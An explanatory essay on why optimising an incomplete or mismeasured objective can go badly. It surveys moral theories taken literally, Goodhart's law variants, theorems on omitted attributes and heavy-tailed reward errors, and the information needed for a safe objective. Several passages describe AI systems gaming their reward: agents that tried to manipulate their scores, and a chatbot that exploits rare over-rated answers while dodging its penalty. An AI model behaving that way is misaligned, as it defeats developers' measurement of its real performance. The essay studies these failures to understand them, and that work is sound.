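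| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alone | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Kill everyone painlessly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone and create happier beings | 120 | 49 | 71 |

A negative utilitarian looks only at the suffering column and chooses the second option, while a traditional utilitarian chooses the third, so neither leaves everyone alone. Knutsson finds the traditional theory's implication worse, because people generally object less to killing that prevents suffering than to killing that makes room for extra happiness.

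Defenders of both theories can reply that killing everyone is unlikely to be the best option in practice. For example, if all sentient life on Earth died, creatures that suffer might evolve again. This is a reasonable defence of a person who holds either theory today, but it is less reassuring when applied to a genie, which could prevent such creatures from evolving or make sure that the replacements were happier.

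### Satisfying desires

Giving people what they want, which may seem safer than deciding what is good for them, is not always possible. Muehlhauser and Helm count a desire as satisfied only if the desired thing really happens, so an experience machine would not be enough. One person's desires can be inconsistent. Someone who preferred the sea to the mountains, the mountains to the city and the city to the sea would want a different holiday whichever one the genie arranged. Different people's desires can also conflict, as when two runners each want to win the same race outright.

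The genie can avoid both difficulties by changing the desires. If it rewires everyone to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground, it can satisfy every desire completely with very little effort. This ignores people's say over what they come to want. They would object to the rewiring beforehand, but the rewiring removes that objection along with their other desires.

An obvious fix is to count only the desires people have before the genie intervenes. That rules out the rewiring, but the original inconsistencies and conflicts remain, and the genie has no instructions for settling them. It could also bind later generations to what people happened to want on the day the genie returned.

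### Following fixed rules

Deontological theories, which forbid certain acts whatever the results, can also go wrong when followed to the letter, though they may seem safer than the theories so far, which judge acts by their results. A strict rule about keeping promises leaves out the good that breaking a promise would do, so it might forbid you to help the victim of a car crash because you had promised to meet someone for lunch. Rules can also conflict, or fail to cover a new situation. A ban on harming humans gives no guidance when every available act, including doing nothing, harms someone.

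Muehlhauser and Helm doubt that rules would restrain a very powerful machine. If the rules were separate from its goals, the machine would treat them as obstacles and might delete them or build another machine without them. If the rules were part of its goals, someone would have to define words such as "harm", and defining harm as pain in the nervous system would bring back the problems of defining pleasure. Danaher thinks some of these worries are weaker than others. In his view, no choice is wrong in a true moral dilemma, so he sees no special danger in a machine having to break a rule when it faces one.

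Many modern deontologists hold a more moderate view, in which the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, shows that this can also lead somewhere terrible. A new child will experience both pain and pleasure, and having the child causes both. Suppose each unit of harm counts ten times as much as a unit of benefit, and the child can expect 70 units of pleasure and 10 of pain:

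70 − (10 × 10) = −30

Having the child is therefore wrong, even though its pleasures outweigh its pains by seven to one. If everyone obeyed, humanity would die out.

The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill have used similar premises to argue that we should do almost nothing. Everyday acts slightly alter the timing of conceptions, and so change which people are born. Anyone who acts therefore helps to cause all the harms that these people and their descendants will suffer or inflict, whereas someone who does nothing only allows harms to happen. Mogensen and MacAskill meant this as a challenge to deontologists, and D'Alessandro thinks deontologists have a good answer.

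A machine with these principles might switch itself off. But suppose its rule was to minimise the number of wrongs it would ever commit, and it expected humans to make it help them settle other galaxies. D'Alessandro reckons that killing about ten billion people painlessly would then be an easy choice if it avoided a high probability of bringing 10²³ new people into existence. This conclusion depends on a disputed reading of deontology that several prominent philosophers defend. A machine that only had to avoid doing wrong now would presumably leave humanity alone.

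J. J. C. Smart argued that any rule has to deal with an indefinite number of unforeseen situations, which limits how much it helps to add exceptions as problems appear. He thought that if you amend a rule whenever following it would do less good than breaking it, you will eventually be left with a single rule, to maximise the probable benefit. That rule is utilitarianism again, and someone still has to define the benefit.

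### Why theories that agree come apart

In ordinary life, people who hold these theories mostly agree about what to do. Scott Alexander's blog post *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) suggests why they disagree so sharply about extreme cases. It starts from the strong correlation between grip strength and arm strength, which usually lets us call someone strong without saying which we mean. But the person with the strongest grip seldom has the strongest arms, so who counts as the strongest depends on which we measure.

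Happiness works in a similar way. Scandinavian countries come out happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. The choice of question doesn't matter when we compare a millionaire with a loving family to a prisoner in chronic pain, but it matters a great deal when we compare Finland with Costa Rica. Two people could learn the word "happy" from easy cases, agree on 99.9 per cent of questions and never notice that they meant slightly different things by it.

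Alexander thinks we learn morality from easy cases too, such as giving to charity and not stealing from the poor. Any theory that philosophers take seriously fits those cases, so the cases give us little reason to prefer one theory to another, or to trust any of them where they disagree.

Alexander also doubts his own comparison. People with a very strong grip still have fairly strong arms, but a universe of blissful nervous tissue, which might be the best outcome for a utilitarian, is an abomination to a religious believer. He prefers to compare moral theories with railway lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, and then the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Many of us have never had to choose a line and think of morality as following all of them at once, so every destination after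 West Oakland seems wrong.

J. J. C. Smart's discussion of poetry and pushpin, a simple children's game, suggests why the lines on the railway map run together for so long before they split. Jeremy Bentham held that the two are equally good if they give equal pleasure, whereas John Stuart Mill thought that some pleasures are higher than others. Yet a schoolmaster who followed Bentham would still encourage poetry, because it holds a reader's interest for life and leads to other pleasures. The things the two philosophers valued usually occur together, so their followers give the same advice. Electrodes in the brain, however, can produce pleasure without the other things Mill valued. An optimiser that searches for the easiest way to produce whatever its objective counts will tend to find such short cuts, and so to separate things that always went together in the cases people had in mind.

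### Discovery or error?

A shocking implication may mean that a theory is wrong, but it may also teach us something. Around 1785 Bentham concluded that the principle of utility gave no reason to punish sex between men, which English law then treated as a capital crime. If he had taken his contemporaries' revulsion as proof against the principle, he would have rejected a good argument. J. J. C. Smart was generally willing to side with utilitarianism over common moral intuitions. His response to cases where it gives jarring results was "so much the worse for common sense ethics," as quoted in a review of his book with Williams.

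Smart called intuitions unreliable and tried to explain how one of them goes wrong. He imagined a universe with a single inhabitant, who falsely believes that other people are in torment and takes great delight in it. Smart thought this universe better than one whose only inhabitant has the same belief and is miserable about it. He admitted that the sadist is repugnant, but compared our reaction to the distaste for cheese of someone who got an electric shock whenever they ate it as a child. In our world sadists do harm, so we have learned to dislike sadism itself, even in an imaginary case where nobody gets hurt.

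This kind of explanation weakens some of the counterexamples more than others. It works for the sadist, who harms no one, because harm to other people is what normally makes sadism bad, but it does not work for the ruler with the weapon, who kills everyone. The electrode operator falls in between. Smart suggested that we hesitate to call him happy partly because we do not want his life now, even though we would be content once we had it. Our reluctance may be a prejudice against an unfamiliar pleasure, or it may show that we care about things besides pleasure.

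Most moral philosophers weigh such cases by reflective equilibrium. They compare general principles with judgements about particular cases and revise whichever they have less reason to believe, until the two fit together. A hedonist, for instance, cannot dismiss every opposing intuition, because the claim that only pleasure is good rests on intuition too. A. C. Ewing, in *Utilitarianism*, asked readers to compare thirty very pleasant years of only a pig's pleasures with twenty-nine equally pleasant years as a reasonably cultivated human being. Someone who would give up the extra year has about as good a reason to doubt hedonism as to believe it.

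The method works least well at the extremes, where neither the theories nor our intuitions have had much testing. But a philosopher's mistake there need not do much harm. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) argue that three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI contain principles that could radically demote human interests, yet propose fairly conservative measures. This may be inconsistent, but it keeps an untested principle from doing much damage. D'Alessandro suspects that if most people learned that their favourite theory condoned a risk of extinction, they would take this as strong evidence against that version of the theory. A machine might follow the theory anyway, and nobody could reverse any extinction that resulted.

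Whether an ethical theory's implication is true is a separate question from whether to let a machine act on it. Alexander says that the divergence of moral theories troubles only people who, like him, think that morality depends on our conception of it. On other views, we should just do whatever is actually right. But even someone who believes in objective moral facts may be wrong about them, or may have built a machine that applies them badly. Some would hold back even without that doubt. D'Alessandro cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers a world in which hedonism is true and a machine could turn all human matter into something that maximises pleasure. Bostrom would still set aside a small part of the universe for human flourishing, even though this would slightly reduce total value.

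### Better statements and longer lists

Some of the genie's outcomes refute only a clumsy definition. If a digital counter reaches its highest number and nobody feels anything, a hedonist can reply that there was never any pleasure. A desire theorist can likewise rule out the rewiring by counting only the desires people already have. But the electrode operator does enjoy himself, and the ruler's weapon does prevent suffering, so those cases count against the theories themselves. Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge that they cannot show that every theory fails. They leave many untested, including theories based on virtue or a social contract, and recommend further study of ideal preference theories, which start from what people would want if they were better informed.

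Popper's defenders can also say that he never held the crude view. He proposed two other principles alongside the reduction of suffering, "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny". J. J. C. Smart, in a later essay also called *Negative Utilitarianism*, agreed that a charitable reader should not take Popper to be a negative utilitarian in the sense that Smart's brother meant. Other philosophers have revised the theory. Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, found no satisfactory version based on pleasure and pain, but thought two versions based on preferences were worth further study. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, adds a concern for autonomy so that the theory does not imply a duty to end sentient life.

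These revisions add something the theory left out, which raises the question of whether a list of values is safer than a single value. R. N. Smart doubted that it was in Popper's case. The usual argument against tyranny is that it leads to misery in the long run, but nobody would be alive to suffer that misery after the weapon was used. Even if "No tyranny" is a separate principle, it conflicts with reducing suffering, and Smart thought that anyone who took reducing suffering seriously would put that first. Knutsson makes a similar point about a theory that values well-being, beauty and courage. Under such a theory, it might still be right to replace our world with a happier and more beautiful one, provided that whoever destroyed ours did so courageously.

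How a theory combines the values on its list also matters. J. J. C. Smart offered a rough comparison in which Mill's theory multiplies pleasure by the other good qualities of an experience, so that an experience without any pleasure is worth nothing. The same idea can apply to a whole plan. Suppose a planner has twelve units of effort to divide among pleasure, knowledge and friendship, and a unit buys two points of pleasure but only one of either of the others. If the objective adds the points together, the best plan puts everything into pleasure:

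24 + 0 + 0 = 24, compared with 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 for equal effort

If the objective multiplies them, that plan is worthless and equal effort is best:

24 × 0 × 0 = 0, compared with 8 × 4 × 4 = 128

Multiplying therefore protects every value on the list but no others. If nobody thought to include freedom, for example, any effort spent on it lowers the score.

Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favour a parliamentary approach, in which several moral theories share influence over a decision. The other theories could then outvote hedonism on the electrodes, but a value that none of them recognised would still be left out. Another option is to keep one theory and add absolute bans on the worst outcomes, but D'Alessandro points out that almost every act carries some small chance of disaster. A ban on any such chance would stop the machine from acting at all. A ban above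 a fixed level of risk would let it act, but if every option exceeded the limit, the ban would give it no reason to prefer a thousand deaths to human extinction.

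## Why does optimisation drive what was left out to extremes?

Muehlhauser and Helm's genie satisfied everyone's desires by the extreme step of rewiring people to want almost nothing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern in an online discussion for Edge, which the philosopher Sven Neth quotes in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). Russell said that when a system optimises over many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. He compared this to the stories of King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie in the lamp.

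Optimisation often, though not always, drives omitted variables to extremes. For example, a cleaning robot's objective does not depend on the colour of the curtains, but the robot gains nothing by changing it. The variables at risk are those that a system can use up or trade away to raise its score.

### Trading away what does not count

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who relies on a robot to improve the world. They describe the world as a list of numerical attributes, and the person always prefers more of each. Every attribute uses resources, and the total used must stay within a limit. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The robot's objective rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. The person knows only one thing about how the robot will behave, which is that it will keep raising its score on this objective.

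Their Theorem 1 is that if the robot settles on a state that maximises its score, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor. Suppose any unmentioned attribute were still above its floor. The robot could lower that attribute a little without losing points, which would free some resources. It could then raise its score by using those resources on an attribute that counts, so the state it had settled on did not maximise its score.

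The proof holds however small the gain is. People who cared about both attributes would stop trading one for the other once the loss outweighed the gain, but the robot's objective gives the unmentioned attribute no weight, so every such trade counts as an improvement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a program that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. The user's attention and the space on the screen are limited, which the model represents as:

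revenue² + engagement² + diversity² + well-being² ≤ 100

Because of the squares, each extra point of an attribute uses more of the budget than the one before. The total is therefore highest, at 20, when each attribute gets 5 points. But revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement in the objective. If the floors are at zero, the program gives about 7.07 points to each of those two attributes and none to the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

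The table shows one possible route to that result, assuming the feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being and the two attributes in each pair move together.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score on the objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further on | 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
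| Nearly finished | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Finished | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the score and the true value rise together, so anyone who checked the program early would think the objective was good. The worst trade comes at the end, when the program gives up the last two points of diversity and well-being for 0.14 points of revenue and engagement. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, true value also rose, levelled off and then fell quickly, whichever two attributes the objective included.

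The model assumes that attributes only compete for resources, but in practice they sometimes support each other. If unhappy users leave the site, the program has to preserve some of their well-being to earn revenue. It will preserve only as much as increases revenue, which may be much less than people want.

### When people end up worse off

Losing everything the objective omits is not always bad. In one of Neth's examples, a fixed budget of five units is split between two goods, one worth one point per unit and the other worth two. Optimising for the second good alone puts all five units into it, which also maximises true value. The omission does no harm because each unit of the second good is worth twice as much as a unit of the first, however much of the second there already is.

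Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the omission does harm. For every level of true value u, the set of states that are worth at least u and fit within the budget (ignoring the floors for now) must be compact. Here that means the set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, any large enough change to the world either exceeds the budget or is bad.

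If the condition holds, fully optimising any objective that omits an attribute brings true value down to any given level u or below, however low u is, provided that the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. Conversely, without compactness, there is an objective that the robot can push to its limit by a route along which true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The proof of the harmful direction builds on the proof of Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that, among the feasible states worth at least u, one has the highest score on the objective. If an unmentioned attribute is still above its floor in that state, the robot can reduce it slightly to raise its score again. But every feasible state with a higher score is worth less than u, so a robot that exceeds this score by any method ends up in an unacceptable state.

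Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition, given some technical assumptions. Returns diminish when, as an attribute increases, putting another unit of resources into it adds less and less value, with the gain approaching zero. This seems true of most things people care about, including money and clean floors.

Neth accepts the theorem but doubts that compactness explains why proxies fail. In his main example, people care equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can fall below zero, and the budget is:

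2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

True value is x + y, and its maximum is about 6.64, with 3.32 of each. Beauty is hard to measure, so the objective counts only happiness. The optimiser reduces beauty to zero, which leaves 2^x = 19 and happiness at about 4.25. Whether this is a disaster depends on the starting point:

| Start (x, y) | True value at the start | True value at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | −1.75 |
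| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | +0.25 |

The compactness condition holds in both rows, but people end up worse off in only one, so the condition is too weak to show that optimisation will make things worse. The theorem describes what would happen if the floors were low enough, and here a floor of zero limits the damage. If beauty could fall to −10, the optimiser would push it that low for a tiny gain in happiness, and true value would end at about −5.7 from either start.

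Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it rules out any scale of value with a lowest possible level. On such a scale, every feasible state is worth at least that level, and the set of feasible states is unbounded when the floors are ignored. Neth shows why this is a problem by converting x + y to a scale between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve. The conversion doesn't change the ranking of states, so the best state is still 3.32 of each and the optimiser still destroys all the beauty. But compactness fails on the new scale, so the harm cannot depend on it.

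Neth proposes two conditions to replace it:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the greatest true value, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance:** at the start, some unmentioned attribute is above its floor, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start.

By Theorem 1, full optimisation takes every unmentioned attribute to its floor, so Minimal Balance implies that it misses the best outcome, and Actual Balance implies that it leaves people worse off than before. Both rows of the table satisfy Minimal Balance, and in both the final state is worth about 2.4 less than the best one. Only the start at (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance, so a world with no beauty can still be slightly better than the start at (2, 2).

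Actual Balance comes close to assuming the harm it explains, but this also makes it useful, because people can judge whether it holds in a particular case without any mathematics. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. If no number of papers could make up for reducing their significance to the minimum, and the department's present papers have some significance, then maximising the count will eventually do harm. The condition also fits Amodei and colleagues' argument that people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking.

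Both theorems describe where optimisation ends, but not how soon it gets there. The English hospital that cancelled follow-up eye appointments did serious harm without cancelling all of them. A program that stopped at the second row of the recommender table would do only good, which is why some remedies involve stopping early or revising the objective during optimisation.

### Objectives that are wrong without leaving anything out

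An objective can also fail because it measures the goal inaccurately, or because it measures something else that usually accompanies the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the relationship between a measure and a goal.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus some random error, so selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tall players will probably be better than average, but not as good as their height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* treats it as the easiest variant to handle, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it by discounting high scores. If all the scores are equally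 unreliable, though, the discount leaves them in the same order, so it corrects expectations without improving the choice.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves beyond the conditions in which the relationship between the measure and the goal was observed. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was built for, so its readings are no longer a good guide to wind damage. Similarly, a straight line may fit a curve well over a short range but badly outside it. This variant is harder to anticipate because the change can't be seen among ordinary options.

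In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure changes its relationship with the goal. For example, building many windmills where the wind is strongest may slow the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a model trained to score answers may score longer ones higher. Selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

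Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The Chicago teachers who altered answer sheets are a better-documented case. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes its results as unlikely to cover this variant, because the models it tested were too weak to manipulate their scores deliberately. Some AI agents have since tried to do so.

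These variants often occur together, and they overlap with omission. Neth points out that the proof of Theorem 1 does not require the objective to include anything that people value. Suppose people care only about how much pupils learn, and the objective counts only test scores. The two usually go together, but if they compete for teaching time, maximising scores leaves learning at its minimum. The original correlation was real, but it came from schools where nobody had yet tried to get as many marks as possible out of every hour.

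### How large an error can be

The damage from random error depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose that every option has a true value and an error, and that each independently follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An optimiser sees only their sum and picks the option with the highest:

| Options searched | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
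|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Half of the winning option's score is error, so anyone who expects it to be as good as its score will be disappointed. But searching harder still finds better options.

Now suppose the values stay the same but the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. With ten options, the largest error is typically about 4, so differences in value still influence which option wins, and the winner is on average better than a random choice. With a million, the largest error is typically about 1,200 and the next largest about 770, while hardly any of the values are above 5. The winner is then almost always the option with the largest error, and its value is on average about 0, no better than a random choice.

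Errors like these are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly with its size than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the contrast more generally for independent values and errors. If the error has a heavy tail and the value has a sufficiently lighter one, then as the required score rises, the expected value returns to what it was before any selection. If the error's tail is light enough and the value has no upper limit, the expected value rises without limit.

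Heavy tails can also defeat a common safeguard in training chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot on a learned reward and penalise it for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward has a heavy tail, the chatbot can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty. It does this by behaving as before nearly all the time and very occasionally giving an answer whose reward is far higher than it should be. When the heavy tail comes from error, the extra reward may bring no improvement in true value.

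*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) modelled a true value that was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. When the error followed an exponential distribution, stricter selection raised the expected true value to a plateau, after which further selection had no effect. When the error followed a power law, which has a heavy tail, the expected true value first rose and then dropped sharply, eventually returning to one half, its average without selection.

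For errors of this second sort, they offer a rough rule about when to stop. If a measure correlates at 0.9 with the true value, which most people would consider excellent, selecting more strictly than about the top half may be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule does not apply everywhere. In another of their cases, where both value and error had heavy tails, harm appeared only when selection reached about one option in four million.

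### When errors favour bad options

Most of these results assume that error is independent of value. Kwa and colleagues give a simple example in which error depends on value. The values follow a bell curve, and the measure is perfectly accurate for every option worth less than −1 or more than 1. Between those limits it makes light-tailed errors that average zero. A very high score is then much more likely to come from a mediocre option with a large error than from an excellent one. As selection gets stricter, the expected value goes to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because an option near the top of the mediocre range needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. Their main point still holds, since the value stops improving even though the measure is right on average at every level.

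El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case. The errors also averaged zero and had the same variance at every level of value, but the errors for the worst options had the heaviest tails. As selection became stricter, it favoured worse and worse options, and their expected value fell without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose measure left out no attributes. The measure used the right formula for the user's satisfaction but underestimated how much past recommendations would shape what the user wanted next. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that did best on the measure scored 61,099 on it but only 986 on the true goal. The best available version for the true goal scored 56,539 on it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider this toy example compelling evidence about real systems, but it does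 show that optimising an otherwise complete objective can produce a poor result if one number in it is wrong.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the possible outcomes into four regimes, according to what happens as the required score rises:

| Regime | Measure among the remaining options | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Still informative | Goes to its maximum |
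| Benign | Becomes uninformative | Still goes to its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum |

Searching among normally distributed options is benign. Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that it stays benign even when value and error are correlated, as long as value varies more than error. The plateau and the return to the average both count as "weak" under this scheme, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier used "strong" for any case where higher scores come to indicate lower value.

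Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong regime also complicates the rule that heavier tails are worse. They gave the lowest values the largest errors. Without selection, the average value was 1. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², options scoring over 100 have an average value of about one ten-thousandth by their formula. If the chance falls faster, as 1/x³, the average is about one millionth. The lighter tail lowers the average more because an option needs an even lower value to produce such a large error. How errors depend on value can therefore matter as much as how large they are.

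Leaving something out creates this kind of dependence. In the recommender with four attributes, the error (the score minus the true value) is the negative of the sum of diversity and well-being. It rises from −12 to 0 as the program uses them up, so relative to other states, the objective most overrates those with the least diversity and well-being. The floor at zero stops the error from rising further. A lower floor would let it rise more, which is why the harm in Theorem 2 depends on how far an unmentioned attribute can fall.

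The evidence on real AI systems is limited. Kwa and colleagues examined two publicly available reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, although the researchers could not search every possible answer. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true performance fell when models strongly optimised a learned reward. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because the errors depend on an answer's true value, and answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes also tend to be bad.

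*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance which regime a general-purpose AI system is in, or at what point more optimisation will start to do harm. To find out, developers would need to know how the error behaves among options they have never seen, which requires the account of true value that they lack. The paper also calls the strong regime a plausible default, because the error can grow along any dimension the objective leaves free. The mathematics does not establish this, since the strong results come from particular distributions that researchers chose to produce them. But the benign results also rely on chosen distributions, and when an objective omits something people value, there is at least one definite reason to expect errors that favour bad options.

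## How much would have to be specified for a goal to be safe?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, argues that an objective given to a powerful enough optimiser is safe only if it includes everything people value. His example, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), is an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which has no intelligence. The user describes an outcome, and the device resets time until that outcome happens. The device can also score outcomes, so that those with better scores are less likely to trigger a reset.

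Suppose your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and cannot reach her. The pump cannot process speech, so you identify her with a photograph and set it to maximise her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

You could rule out explosions, but then she might fall from an upstairs window and break her neck. You would also want her to escape without burns or terror. You would prefer that the family dog did not die fetching help, though you would accept its death if that saved her. Each condition you add rules out one bad way of getting her out and leaves the others open. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality.

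How badly the pump goes wrong depends on how much you ask of it. Suppose a firefighter has a 10 per cent chance of carrying her 20 metres to safety, and there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion throwing her 100 metres. If you ask only for her to be at least 20 metres away, a rescue is 10,000 times as likely as an explosion. If you ask for 100 metres, the rescue falls short, and an explosion may be the most likely way left to get her that far.

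### Complexity and fragility

Yudkowsky claims that human values are complex, so a full description of them would be long, and that they are fragile, so a small error in the description could be disastrous. These claims are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. A photograph takes millions of numbers to describe but is not harmed by a few wrong pixels, whereas a telephone number is short but reaches the wrong person if one digit is wrong.

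The argument for fragility comes from Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom, our desire not to keep doing the same thing. It finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. He also imagines a mind that values all the right feelings but does not care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither, much like someone in Nozick's experience machine.

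Yudkowsky claims that some small omissions can destroy nearly all value under strong optimisation, but not that all of them would: "Not every single blow will shatter all value". His point in the earlier essay was about how much information has to go into a superintelligent machine's goals. In a note he added to that essay in 2024, he denied having argued that such a machine would fail to understand human values.

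The boredom example depends on how values combine. If they multiply, as in the plan worth 24 × 0 × 0, a future without variety is worthless however good the repeated experience is, but if they add, it might still be worth a great deal. Many people would share Yudkowsky's horror at the endless replay, but that reaction is an untested intuition about an extreme case.

### How many bits would it take?

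Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to calculate how much information a safe objective must contain. In their model, before the optimiser has learned anything about the world, a designer fixes an objective that scores only outcomes. The optimiser then learns exactly how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected score. They measure the information the objective carries about the true values in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. To convey that information, the designer needs a message at least that many bits long, whether it consists of written rules or human ratings.

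Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. Contemporary value is the best result anyone can expect from a policy chosen without any information about the world or people's values. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and be useless but harmless. Primordial value is the best result anyone can expect from a highly capable optimiser whose objective contains no information about people's values. Such a superintelligent robot would rearrange the world to fit an arbitrary pattern, which would probably be terrible for people. On a scale from −1 to 1, they expect primordial value to be close to zero and contemporary value to be well above it. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

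They also define the attainability of an outcome as the highest probability with which an optimiser that knows the world could bring it about. The designer does not yet know which world is real, so this probability is an average over the possible worlds.

Theorem 1 says that if an objective keeps the expected result at or above the threshold t, then:

bits required ≥ D ÷ a

Here a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. D depends on the threshold and on a baseline term b, which is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results behind it:

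D = t × log₂(t ÷ b) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t) ÷ (1 − b))

Statisticians call D a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Roughly, it is the information needed to raise the chance of success from b to t. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01:

D = 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505) ≈ 2.33 bits

If the most attainable outcome has an attainability of one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.33 million bits.

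Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a toy case, illustrated here with the same numbers. Every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and one in a hundred is safe. The outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, and only the outcomes in one group will turn out to be possible. The designer has to score all the outcomes without knowing which group that will be, and the optimiser will choose the top-scoring outcome in it. For an even chance of safety, the top outcome must be safe in about half of the groups, whereas random scoring would make it safe in about one in a hundred. Closing that gap takes about 2.33 bits of information per group. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one group doesn't help with the others, so the designer needs about 2.33 million bits in total.

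The total is less than a third of a megabyte, about the size of a short novel stored as plain text. That is hardly a prohibitive amount of information, so the theorem supports a pessimistic conclusion only if the baseline term or the attainability is far smaller than in this example:

| Baseline term | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 0.29 megabytes |
| 0.000001 | 1 in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
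| 0.01 | 1 in a trillion | 290 gigabytes |

Making the baseline term 10,000 times smaller multiplies the requirement by only about four. Reducing the attainability has a much larger effect, because the requirement grows in direct proportion to the reduction.

Marklund and colleagues think the real figures are enormous. They consider an AI agent that maintains a company's software, where an outcome is the record of everything the agent will observe. They suggest that specifying one record might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of them in case the first choices are unattainable.

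But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of each record in itself. If one record in a thousand is safe, about ten bits can pick out a safe one, however long the records are. D reaches terabytes only if safe records are extremely rare. They may well be, because most possible sequences of data are meaningless noise. In practice, a designer could exclude most of the noise with a short rule, but Theorem 1 assumes that no such rule exists.

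### When outcomes resemble one another

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. For the Outcome Pump, this would mean that your objection to your mother dying in an explosion was no evidence that you would object to her dying in a fall. You would have to record a separate judgement for every possible event. Yudkowsky likewise describes the ever-growing wish as a giant lookup table, but points out that people do not think like this. You reject the explosion because you foresee that your mother would die, and you would reject the fall for the same reason.

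The theorem also assumes that what people value is unrelated to what the world makes possible. That is doubtful too, since people have learned to value many things by living in the world as it is.

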